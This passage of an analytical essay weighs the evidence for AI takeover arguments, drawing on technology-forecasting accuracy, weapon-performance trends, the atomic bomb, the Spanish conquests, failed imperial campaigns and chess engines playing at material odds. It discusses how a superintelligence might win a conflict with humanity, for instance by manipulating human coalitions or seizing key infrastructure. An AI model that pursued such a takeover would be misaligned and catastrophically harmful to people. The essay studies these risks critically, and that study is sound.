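Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed this assessment for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimates that about 45% of the forecasts overall were judged accurate. Albright's eight panelists rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. The best-rated forecasts included business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap, effective defence against ballistic missiles.

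Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list of a hundred innovations, which on its own might mean only that they thought each one fairly likely. But Muehlhauser points to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, odds of five to one in favour, is a probability of 83%. If the first hundred were more likely than these, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of them more than 83%.

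Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967 and its capabilities rising. An AI would run on computers, but people can't predict what a particular program will do with them from a forecast that they will become cheap and common.

### Predicting that something will happen, and when

Another review of technology forecasts found much lower accuracy, mainly because it used a stricter test. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Expert judgement was best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to put events too early as too late.

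According to Kott and Perconti, about 38 to 39% of this study's forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of the longer-range ones did. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the time horizon on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1995 about 2020, the event had to happen between the middle of 2012 and the middle of 2027. A technology that arrived in 2005 would fail this test but pass Kott and Perconti's, which required only that it exist by 2020.

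The study also discarded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14% covers few if any of the periods that Kott and Perconti examined. The two results are compatible, because experts can often name something that will arrive within a generation but are poor at dating it. The date matters to an army because a defence that is ready five years late may be useless.

### Eight centuries of small arms

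Forecasters may also be able to predict how well future weapons will perform without knowing how they will work. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, looked for a trend in the performance of weapons that one foot soldier can carry and fire, from medieval bows to assault rifles. They collected data on more than 120 weapons, mostly Western European and American.

No single property of these weapons improved steadily. The researchers therefore combined four of them into one score, which they called a figure of regularity:

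score = 0.0000011 × V^2.0 × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

V is the projectile's speed in metres per second as it leaves the weapon, D the effective range in metres, M the projectile's mass in kilograms, and R the number of shots per minute. Because D has a high exponent, doubling the range multiplies the score by about five, while doubling the rate of fire multiplies it by only 1.3.

The score follows a curve that rises faster and faster:

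log₁₀(score) = 1.0 + 0.00000827 × (year − 1200)²

The fit has an R² of 0.955, so the curve accounts for 95.5% of the variation in the logarithm of the score. The fit is less precise than this suggests, because the score itself rose roughly a hundred-thousandfold. Applying both formulas to some of the weapons in the data gives a better idea of the scatter.

| Weapon | Year | Score | Value on the curve |
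|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow | 1180 | 29 | 10 |
| Early hand-held gun | 1350 | 5 | 15 |
| Wheel-lock musket | 1595 | 680 | 200 |
| Brown Bess musket | 1722 | 1,100 | 1,800 |
| Berdan rifle | 1870 | 21,000 | 52,000 |
| M27 assault rifle | 2008 | 1.1 million | 2.5 million |

Individual weapons deviate from the curve by up to a factor of about three. The regularity is still impressive over eight centuries, but part of it arises because Kott and colleagues chose the four exponents to make the score follow a smooth curve. The exponents therefore do not independently measure how useful each property was in battle.

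In a fairer test, they fitted the score using only data available in 1800 or 1900 and compared it with later weapons. The average error was about 11%, which must refer to the logarithm of the score, since the weapons' actual scores scatter far more widely. For a modern rifle, an 11% error in the logarithm puts the score off by a factor of between four and five. Unlike a forecaster in 1800, the researchers also knew how weapons would develop when they chose which properties and curve shapes to try.

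Even a perfect curve would not have shown which weapon to expect. The gun of 1350 scored about a sixth as much as the longbow of 1180, so someone using the score to pick the weapon of the future would have chosen the bow. The curve has the same limit for forecasts made today. It implies that the best small arms of 2050 will score about six times as high as the best in the data. Kott and colleagues show that current research could supply nearly all of this increase through much heavier and slightly faster bullets, combined with computerised aiming that extends the range by 70%. More than doubling the range alone would also be enough.

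The trend may also be slowing. The curve reached the score of the best weapon in the data in about 1991. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, quotes a forecaster from around 1968 who thought that the rifle, machine-gun, mortar and artillery had "attained their definitive forms", and so far he has been largely right about the rifle.

In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019), the same researcher describes a second trend. It covers a wider range of weapons that fire directly at their targets, from bowmen to tanks, and depends mainly on how much energy a weapon can deliver per second for each kilogram of the whole system. That amount took about 60 years to double before the 1830s and about 15 years afterwards.

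An officer in 1825 who had somehow measured the trend and extended it by 200 years would have expected roughly a tenfold improvement. Because the pace changed within about a decade, the real improvement over nearly the same period was several thousandfold. He would have correctly expected defeat but underestimated the margin by a factor of hundreds.

Kott explains why trends can stay steady while designs change. Each design improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, until a new design overtakes it. The overall trend continues only if someone keeps inventing replacements, so a forecaster who extends it by several decades is counting on inventions that nobody can yet describe.

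### Atomic bombs before and after fission

The atomic bomb is the best-known case both of a weapon that people foresaw and of one that experts dismissed. *Strange even to the men who used them* (Wellerstein, 2026) traces the idea to the chemist Frederick Soddy. In lectures published in 1909, Soddy explained that uranium contained enormous energy that nobody knew how to release on demand. He did not suggest using it in a weapon, but H. G. Wells did in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which airmen drop "atomic bombs" during a war set in 1956.

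Wells was right about the source of the energy and its importance in war, and his date was only 11 years late. He was wrong about how the bombs would work. His airmen lift them over the side of the plane by hand, and each bomb keeps exploding for weeks, releasing half its energy in the first 17 days. A real atomic bomb releases nearly all its explosive energy in about a millionth of a second.

In his other famous novels, Wells imagined a time machine, an invisible man and an invasion from Mars, none of which has come about. A reader in 1914 would have needed some way to tell which of his ideas to take seriously.

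Others took up the idea long before anyone could build the weapon. In 1922 newspapers around the world quoted an unnamed British scientist who predicted that people would harness the atom within "five, ten, or at the outside twenty years". The first nuclear reactor started in December 1942, just over 20 years later. Winston Churchill wondered in 1924 whether "a bomb no bigger than an orange" might one day destroy a block of buildings.

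Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, was much more doubtful. The physicist Leo Szilard later recalled reading in the newspapers in September 1933 that Rutherford, in a speech, had called talk of releasing atomic energy on an industrial scale "moonshine". The exact wording is uncertain because Szilard was remembering a press report, and his recollections contain at least one error, dating the discovery of artificial radioactivity to 1933 instead of early 1934. Rutherford's remark, as Szilard reports it, was about industrial power and did not mention bombs.

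According to Wellerstein, the remark set Szilard thinking. As he crossed a London street, he realised that an element which released two neutrons for every one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in spring 1934 and wanted to keep it secret, because he had read Wells and understood what such a reaction might mean. But he didn't know of any element that behaved this way, and after some searching he largely set the question aside.

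In late 1938 Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner, Fritz Strassmann and Otto Frisch discovered that uranium nuclei can split. Physicists had debated atomic energy for about four decades, yet the discovery surprised them. The first atomic bomb exploded less than seven years later.

Some people close to the project doubted it even then. According to Literary Hub's *How Literature Predicted and Portrayed the Atom Bomb*, General Leslie Groves, who led the American effort, at first thought it "a crazy Buck Rogers project", after the science-fiction hero. President Harry Truman recalled in his memoirs that Admiral William Leahy, his chief of staff, told him in 1945, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the bomb would never go off. Truman published this a decade later, so it too is better evidence of Leahy's opinion than of his exact words.

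If Truman remembered correctly, the case resembles strong uncontainability, because Leahy knew of the plan and still didn't expect it to work. His expertise in chemical explosives gave him little help in judging a nuclear bomb. But the physicists who designed the bomb could have explained to him why they expected it to work, whereas in a conflict with a superintelligence there might be no people who could give such an explanation.

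### Thirty years and two hundred

Wells could imagine an atomic bomb three decades early because scientists had already discovered radioactivity. An officer in 1825 could have imagined improvements to rifles and rockets, which armies already had, and to balloons, which the French had used for observation in the 1790s. But he had no basis for predicting radar or nuclear weapons, because nobody had yet discovered radio waves or radioactivity. Over longer periods, more of the new weapons depend on facts that nobody knew at the start.

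The size of the advantage also varies by period. The small-arms curve allows a rough comparison between infantry weapons of 2025 and older ones.

| Opponent's weapons date from | Advantage of 2025 in the score |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.4 times |
| 1995 | 2.5 times |
| 1925 | 19 times |
| 1825 | 250 times |

The score does not measure fighting power, and Kott and colleagues warn against treating it as a full account of a weapon's performance. Still, an advantage of 2.5 times is smaller than the factor by which some weapons' scores differ from the curve, so a 30-year lead in rifles might be hard to notice in battle, while a 200-year lead would be obvious.

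The 1825 comparison therefore fits an AI that is something like two centuries ahead of humanity in technology and has turned that knowledge into working equipment. If the AI's lead were closer to 20 or 30 years of human research, the record suggests that specialists would already have thought of many of its weapons, especially those based on information technology. They would be less likely to know which ones it had built. The history of forecasting doesn't show how fast an AI could gain a technological lead.

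A short lead could still be decisive if it included the right discovery. In 1945 the United States was only four years ahead of the Soviet Union in building an atomic bomb, but during those years no other country had one. The bomb could not have been predicted from the steady trends in rifles and tanks. Such discoveries seem to be rare, so a superintelligence could not count on making one with a lead of a few years, though it would probably make several with a lead of two centuries.

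## Conquests by small forces and defeats of advanced ones

A superintelligence would begin a conflict with few soldiers and little equipment of its own, so premise 4 needs a reason to think that a small side can defeat a very large one. Proponents often point to the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 16th century. Kokotajlo (2020), who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, examined those of Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque around the Indian Ocean. He warned that he was not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail.

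| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1519 | 1532 | 1506 |
| European soldiers | about 500 | 168 | usually about 1,000 |
| Horses | about 15 | about 60 | hardly any |
| Guns | a few cannon, some handguns | a few | ships' cannon, sometimes fewer guns than the enemy |
| Opponent | an empire of several million | a larger empire, in civil war and plague | rich trading states |
| Result | took the capital in 1521 | full Spanish control by 1572 | took several major ports |

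Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if its technology and strategy are only somewhat better, it knows little about the region, and it is also fighting its own side. Cortés, for example, had no permission for his expedition and had to defeat a Spanish army that came to arrest him.

Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain these victories. He thinks that if Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his equipment and then gone home, they would not have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts along the African coast for about a century.

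In the thought experiment, the local warriors have the weapons but not the ships. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend counts ships, navigation and even printing presses as part of Spanish technology. Ships brought Cortés more horses, gunpowder and trained men, none of which the 500 warriors could have obtained without ships.

The Spanish advantage in Mexico was also probably more than modest. The Mexica, who ruled the Aztec empire from their capital, Tenochtitlan, had no iron, horses or gunpowder, whereas people in the Middle East had been making iron tools for more than 2,500 years. Townsend writes that metal armour made the Spaniards nearly impervious to arrows and that they were almost invincible on open ground. In one campaign, they fought many battles over several weeks before Cortés recorded the first death in his company.

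Afonso is a better example of a modest advantage, because his opponents had cannon and gunpowder too. But he captured ports instead of whole empires and had more support from home. Kokotajlo says Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, which overstates his success. Afonso took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 but failed to take Aden in 1513, and Portugal never fully closed the Red Sea to rival traders. In these three cases, the men with the largest lead in technology made the largest conquests.

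### How Tenochtitlan fell

The conquest of Mexico took a little over two years. Some of its decisive steps would have surprised any defender, but others were easy to foresee.

| Date | Step | Could the Mexica have anticipated it? |
|---|---|---|
| From spring 1519 | Spaniards fight with horses, steel and gunpowder | Not before the first reports of battle |
| September 1519 | Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Mexica, joins Cortés | Yes |
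| November 1519 to April 1520 | Cortés enters the city and at some point seizes the emperor, Moctezuma | Partly |
| May 1520 | Cortés defeats the larger Spanish force that came to arrest him and recruits its men | Hardly |
| Autumn 1520 | Smallpox reaches the city | No |
| May to August 1521 | Cortés besieges the city with a huge allied army and 13 armed sailing boats | Mostly |

The most astonishing step in Kokotajlo's account comes when Cortés takes Moctezuma hostage in the emperor's own palace and rules through him. Cortés claimed to have arrested Moctezuma a week after arriving, but Townsend doubts that it happened so early. Cortés had a legal reason to claim an early arrest. The Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so it helped if Moctezuma had submitted before his people rebelled. Cortés also told nobody outside Mexico about his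 supposed success for months. Townsend finds good evidence for an arrest in April 1520, when the rival Spanish force had landed and Cortés had little left to lose.

Taking a ruler hostage was an old European tactic that Spaniards had already used in the Caribbean. The Mexica could have imagined it, but they probably did not know how often the Spaniards used it.

The Spaniards came close to losing. While Cortés was away dealing with the new arrivals, his deputy, Pedro de Alvarado, attacked unarmed dancers at a religious festival, and the city revolted. Between 400 and 600 Spaniards and at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans died as they fled along the causeways.

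The Mexica also learned from the fighting. They had seen Spanish boats on their lake before the uprising, and during the siege they drove stakes into the lake bed to trap the new ones. They fixed captured swords to poles for use against horses. But they had to devise these responses during the war, while the Spaniards kept receiving supplies by sea.

Horses and steel surprised the Mexica at first, and smallpox surprised everyone, including the Spaniards who brought it. The alliance with Tlaxcala mattered at least as much, and any Mexica noble could have predicted that Tlaxcala might join a powerful newcomer. The conquest of Mexico is therefore better evidence that a small force can win than that it would win by a method nobody could foresee.

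### Disease and allies

Several readers told Kokotajlo that he had neglected disease. He added a caveat that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories.

In a discussion of his essay, Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had fled the city, that it also struck Cortés's allies, and that a huge army still defended the city in the final battle. Afonso had no help from an epidemic. Townsend agrees that disease weakened both sides in Mexico and so did not decide the outcome.

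The troop numbers support his argument up to a point. Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. If disease had killed nine in ten of the defenders, they would still have outnumbered the original Spaniards by about 100 to 1. But an epidemic can weaken a society out of proportion to the number of deaths, because it kills leaders and the people who grow the food. Smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor within about three months of his taking power. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Disease therefore explains more of the conquest in Peru than in Mexico.

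The other explanation is that Cortés had a large army by the time he won. At the final assault he had about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The two sides may have been about equal in number.

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall argues that the conquest was, in the words of Publishers Weekly's review, "in many respects a civil war between natives". Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, argues that the question historians have spent centuries on, how so few Spaniards defeated whole empires, is misleading. Restall now thinks that even the phrase "native allies" puts the Spaniards too much at the centre, because local leaders often made the alliances for their own purposes. Tlaxcala, for example, wanted to destroy Tenochtitlan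 and succeeded.

Kokotajlo already counts the alliances as part of the conquerors' skill. He suggests that an AI takeover might look more like humans fighting other humans, with AI advisers who end up in charge, than like humans fighting robots. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a small force must do its own fighting. But it doesn't show that the Spaniards were unusually cunning, since Tlaxcala had its own reasons to look for help.

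Townsend argues that technology explains why the Spaniards ended up ruling their allies as well as their enemies. Tlaxcala fought the Spaniards before joining them, and Cortés wrote that he burned more than ten of its villages, one with over 3,000 houses. His horsemen could reach civilians faster than Tlaxcala's warriors could protect them. The Tlaxcalans also understood that more Spaniards could come by sea. Townsend concludes that Cortés "or some other soon-to-follow expedition" was bound to defeat the Mexica, though Cortés himself might easily have failed.

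The Spanish conquest only partly supports the argument. A large technological lead can let a few people control a coalition that could crush them. But if the Spanish victory was inevitable, it was because a whole society across the ocean could keep sending expeditions. An AI would have a similar advantage only if other copies of it survived a failed first attempt.

Kokotajlo's reading after publication included William Prescott, whose history of the conquest of Mexico appeared in 1843. Dyck criticises that tradition for treating European men as the main actors and indigenous people as secondary. Townsend's modern work supports Kokotajlo's argument about smallpox, but his view that European cunning made the difference calls for more caution. That doubt does not undermine his limited claim that a small group with better technology can gain control of a much larger society if it can join a conflict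 already under way there.

### When the better-equipped side lost

On 22 January 1879, about 20,000 Zulus destroyed a British camp at Isandlwana in southern Africa. The camp had roughly 1,700 defenders, about half of them African auxiliaries. The British soldiers had two field guns and modern rifles that a trained man could fire up to twelve times a minute. Most of the Zulus fought with spears, though some had old muskets.

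The British commander, Lord Chelmsford, had not fortified the camp. That morning he took more than half of his column to look for the Zulu army, which was a few miles from the camp in another direction. The remaining troops formed a thin line too far from the camp, and the Zulus went around both ends. Historians still dispute whether the men in the line also ran short of cartridges. About 1,300 people on the British side died.

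The Zulus captured about a thousand modern rifles but had little time to learn to use them well. Britain sent reinforcements, and in July its troops, fighting in a tight square with artillery and Gatling guns, defeated the Zulu army at Ulundi. The better-equipped side had lost a battle through overconfidence but still won the war in less than six months.

Ethiopia did better because it had prepared for longer. Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying rifles and artillery from European suppliers, including Italy, which had hoped to make Ethiopia a protectorate. On 1 March 1896, near Adwa, his army of perhaps 100,000, most of whom had firearms, faced about 17,000 troops under Italian command.

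Both armies were running out of food. The Italian general, Oreste Baratieri, had considered retreating, but his government was pressing him for a victory. His columns advanced at night with poor maps and lost contact with one another, and the Ethiopians defeated them separately. About 6,000 men on the Italian side died. The Italian prime minister resigned within days, and in October Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, and occupied the country until 1941.

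The United States lost the Vietnam War, although it won most of the large battles. At the peak it had over 500,000 troops there and far more aircraft than its opponents. North Vietnam received rifles, artillery and anti-aircraft missiles from the Soviet Union and China, and moved supplies south along jungle routes through Laos and Cambodia. Its soldiers learned to fight so close to American units that American artillery and aircraft risked hitting their own side.

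The United States also chose not to invade North Vietnam, partly because its leaders feared China would enter the war. About 58,000 Americans and well over a million Vietnamese died. The North's leaders accepted such losses because they were fighting for control of their own country, while many Americans came to think the war was not worth fighting. American combat troops had left by 1973, and the North won in 1975.

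Greater intelligence would protect against some of these causes of defeat more than others. A superintelligence would be unlikely to repeat Chelmsford's mistake, and it would not need voters to support a long war. But a commander with good judgement can still lose if the army runs out of food, and an AI might also depend on supplies that others could cut off.

Humanity might not have all of the defenders' advantages either. Ethiopia and North Vietnam obtained modern weapons from powerful states. Against a superintelligence, people would have no comparable supplier unless they controlled other AI systems of similar ability. They would have at least as strong a reason to keep fighting as the Vietnamese did, but that would help only if they still had the means to fight.

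Time to learn may matter most. Dyck reports that some Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. A few years after the conquest began, rebels under Manco Inca wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital. They had to learn after losing their emperor and much of their territory, whereas Menelik had years to prepare before the decisive battle.

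### How people choose their precedents

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked. After considering Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that there would be a third story like theirs from around the same time, looked for one, and found Afonso. This search is weak evidence, because someone looking for another success will not find a failure. He also argues that the conquistadors did not have many failures and only a few successes.

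Many Spanish expeditions in the Americas failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander who had come to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Alvarado tried to seize the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534. According to Dyck, he lost many people crossing the snowbound Andes, then found that another Spaniard had got there first. In Virginia, an indigenous man named Paquiquineo, who had lived among the Spanish for years, led a rebellion that killed all but one of the Europeans in a new settlement. The New York Review of Books reports that King Philip II then cancelled further exploration of that coast.

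These failures suggest that a small force also needs a central authority it can seize. The Aztec and Inca empires had capitals to capture and rulers whom millions obeyed. The Maya had many separate kingdoms, and the last independent one held out until 1697. Humanity today has no single ruler or capital, which would make it harder to conquer the way Cortés conquered the Aztecs, although its power grids and computer networks may offer other points of control.

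The economist James Miller collected many more cases in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which pairs thirteen risks from superintelligence with historical cases. On takeover, he lists the same three conquests along with the Normans, the Bolsheviks, the British East India Company and others. One reader objected that the essay needed to examine the many cases in which societies and living things fight off such threats. Most bodies control most potential cancers, for instance, and most national guards do not seize the government. Miller agreed that the essay "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses".

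Some of his own examples support the opposite conclusion. He notes that a large coalition eventually removed Napoleon and that Roman senators assassinated Julius Caesar. His paragraph on the European division of Africa does not mention Adwa, where Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896.

One good example is enough to show that a small force can sometimes conquer a large society. But the claim that a superintelligent AI would probably win depends on how often such attempts succeed, which a list of successes cannot show. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 small expeditions tried to conquer large societies and six succeeded. A list of the six would look impressive, but the success rate would be 15%. If only eight had tried, the list would be the same and the rate would be 75%.

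A fair sample would have to include every attempt that met set starting conditions, such as a maximum size for the attacking force and a minimum lead in technology, regardless of the outcome. It would need to define success in advance, including whether to count battles or wars, because the Zulus won the battle of Isandlwana but lost the war to Britain. It should also account for cases that influenced one another, since Pizarro copied Cortés, and for small expeditions that vanished leaving little record.

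The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied about 200 conflicts between 1800 and 1998 in which one side had at least five times the other's material power. The weaker side won nearly 30% of them, and just over half of those fought after 1950, so material superiority is far from a guarantee of victory. An AI would begin as the weaker side by this measure, but these figures are not its odds of winning, because many of the weaker winners were defending their own country with help from its people.

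Wars might be the wrong basis for estimating the risk from superhuman AI, even if the sample of wars were perfect. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several kinds of past event that might serve as starting points for such an estimate, while acknowledging that a superhuman AI would be "in a real sense unprecedented". Starting from colonial wars will give a different estimate than starting from encounters between species, and we cannot tell from history which to choose.

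### Equal minds on both sides

Both sides in all these wars were human, and neither was naturally more intelligent. Townsend insists on this point about Mexico. She follows the scientist Jared Diamond in attributing the technological gap to differences in the available crops, which let farming and the inventions that came with it develop earlier in Eurasia.

Proponents think the comparison with the Spanish conquistadors understates the danger. Miller argues that a superintelligence would have a far larger lead in foresight over humanity than Cortés had over the Mexica, so it should be able to achieve more with fewer resources. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI the same advantages that greater experience gave the conquistadors.

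Critics can reply that if Cortés won with steel, horses, ships and allies, his victory is no evidence of what greater intelligence would achieve without them. A cleverer Cortés who had arrived alone and unarmed might have become an adviser to Moctezuma, or might have died. Miller's inference works only if an AI could use its intelligence to gain the kinds of advantage that won these wars, and the conquests provide no example of this.

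Conquests by small forces provide a good answer to the objection that humanity's numbers and control of its own territory would keep it safe. The Mexica had both, as well as a capable army that once drove the Spaniards out. They still lost, partly because many of their neighbors chose to fight alongside the Spaniards.

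## When the weaker player wins

Wars are poor evidence of how much extra equipment it takes to offset a gap in intelligence, because nobody can rerun a war with a cleverer general and everything else unchanged. Chess offers better evidence because a strong player can give a weaker one odds by starting without some pieces. If the two then score equally, the missing pieces offset the difference in skill.

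A weaker player can also win by luck or because the stronger one has a blind spot. Programs far better than any human have lost in all of these ways, but a war would lack some of the conditions that made those defeats possible.

### An extra queen

titotal put his chance of beating Stockfish in an ordinary game at less than one in a million. He wanted to know how many pieces the program would have to give up before he could win. He played Stockfish 14 at the highest level on Lichess, a free chess website, where it took about a second per move. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full set without the king is worth 39.

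| Missing from Stockfish's side | Points at the start | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 to 30 | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | 2 wins in 4 games |
| Rook | 39 to 34 | 1 win and 1 draw in about 50 games |
| Knight | 39 to 36 | no wins in a few games |

The samples are small. Nine wins in ten games are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, and two wins in four games give only a very rough estimate. Still, someone with no realistic hope in an ordinary game could clearly win with an extra queen.

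His method was simple. He avoided blunders by keeping his pieces defended and staying away from clever tactics, and he traded pieces whenever he could. Even trades leave the lead at 9 points but reduce what each side has left. If each side has lost pieces worth t points, the ratio of his material to Stockfish's is:

(39 − t)/(30 − t) = 1 + 9/(30 − t)

The ratio starts at 1.3, rises to 1.5 once both sides have lost all their knights and bishops, and reaches about 2.1 once the rooks are gone too. Trading also left Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with.

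titotal did much worse in the rook games than the point count suggests. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, so at first he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time he could use his extra rook, he had usually lost most of his lead. Humanity would have the same problem with resources that took months to mobilise.

titotal was responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity to an amateur facing a grandmaster and argued that there was no point in going into the details of such a fight. titotal answered that the same reasoning would make it "obvious" that Stockfish could beat him without a queen, and it couldn't. He concluded that for any level of intelligence there is some imbalance of resources that it cannot overcome.

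This is certainly true of chess at the extreme, since a player with only a king cannot win. But we can't infer from chess how large the imbalance would have to be in a war. titotal says so himself, and adds that humans would need a numerical advantage far greater than 30%, because generals have often won while heavily outnumbered. He also concludes, more hopefully, that a less intelligent AI working with humans might defeat a more intelligent one with fewer resources.

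The value of a handicap depends on the skill of the player who receives it. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the chess program Komodo, on what an extra knight is worth. For a player near the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster, it makes up for a gap of about 1,000 rating points. Kaufman, rated about 2400, broke even with students rated around 1800 when he gave them a knight, so at their level it was worth about 600 points. Between typical eight-year-olds it might be worth 50, because they lose pieces by accident all the time. As a child, titotal often lost to his father even with an extra queen.

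Humanity's material lead would therefore be worth less if people used it badly. An army that attacks the wrong target, or a government that takes a month to decide, wastes its advantage much as a child wastes extra pieces in chess.

### Engines trained to play from behind

Critics of the experiment replied that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. Its developers had tuned it for games that begin with equal forces, and it chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect play, so it tends to pick the one that delays defeat longest. A human grandmaster would set traps that an amateur is likely to fall into.

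Volunteers have since built the kind of opponent the critics had in mind, using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes the program play as if its opponent were weaker. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that an engine giving odds must keep up the tension and often has to accept an even worse position to create winning chances. But ordinary networks played badly when more pieces were missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), they evaluated some positions as though missing bishops were still on the board.

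The volunteers then trained a network specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the training games, in which the earlier version played without a knight against an engine that imitated strong humans. The network could learn from these games where humans tend to make mistakes.

The program's search for moves also needed to change. An ordinary search looks at the opponent's possible replies and concentrates more and more on the best ones. With enough time it finds the correct answer to each trap and rejects the trap, on the assumption that the opponent will find the answer too. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, proposed a search that fixes its estimate of the opponent's replies after looking at them a few times but continues to search its own moves in full, so it keeps planning against an opponent who makes mistakes. Joshi tested both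 methods by having them play without a queen against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain point, more thinking made the ordinary program play worse. In the forum discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Kaufman (2025) gave the same explanation, that a program searching deeper finds every move hopeless and picks the one that would last longest against a program like Stockfish. Intelligence helped the side with less material much more once the program also had a realistic model of its opponent.

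### How far the break-even point has moved

The results against grandmasters changed within a year. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that David Navara easily beat the first knight-odds version in March 2024, but that Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, lost to the specially trained version in December. The later results in the table come from Kaufman and the project's own reports, and a draw counts as half a point.

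| When | Missing from Leela's side | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Knight | David Navara | 3 out of 10 |
| By November 2024 | Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 out of 18 |
| December 2024 | Knight | Awonder Liang | 9.5 out of 14 |
| May 2025 | Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 14 out of 16 |
| Mid-2025 | Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 9.5 out of 14 |
| November 2025 | Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 22 out of 31 |
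| Early 2026 | Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 14 out of 34 |

Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, started with an extra knight and scored 2 points out of 16 against Leela, which was better than most. Other players from the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version, according to *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Nakamura also lost with an extra rook, which surprised him.

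Xiong's result needs a different reading because it was an exception. The project had offered $300 to the first strong player to score more than half against an engine that gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, and only Xiong came out ahead. Beating the engine took more than 70 moves on average.

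Most of these games allowed each player only a few minutes, which favors a computer. The event in Jerusalem is a better test because the humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds for every move. Their average rating was 2166. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that at this speed, a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and a player rated about 2600 would break even with an extra knight. The rook figure may be too low, since most of the players were young and probably stronger than their ratings. The knight figure is based on only two slow games in Jerusalem and on results from faster games. Everyone who beat Leela with an extra rook scored at least 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure.

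The same account compares these games with three-minute games against members of the world's top 50, who also had an extra rook. Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones, so the extra thinking time was worth about 600 points to the humans.

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the break-even point at queen odds in fast games is about 2400, close to the level of an international master. If slower play makes the same difference as it does at rook odds, the break-even point in slow games would be about 1800. titotal's rating of 1100 corresponds to about 1460 on FIDE's corrected scale, and a player who wins 90% of the time should break even at a rating about 380 points lower, or about 1080. On this rough estimate, a program built for odds raised the break-even point for a missing queen by about 700 points.

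That is a large change, and it means titotal's results understate how much skill can make up for. The imbalance he had in mind still exists, but it has to be larger. In a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played about fifteen ordinary games in their life describes playing against Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. After nine games, one of which ended in stalemate, they won by defending their pieces and trading, as titotal had done.

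Leela could probably improve too. The same article points out that the engine learned from a model of human players in general, and could in principle use one person's past games to prepare for that person's mistakes.

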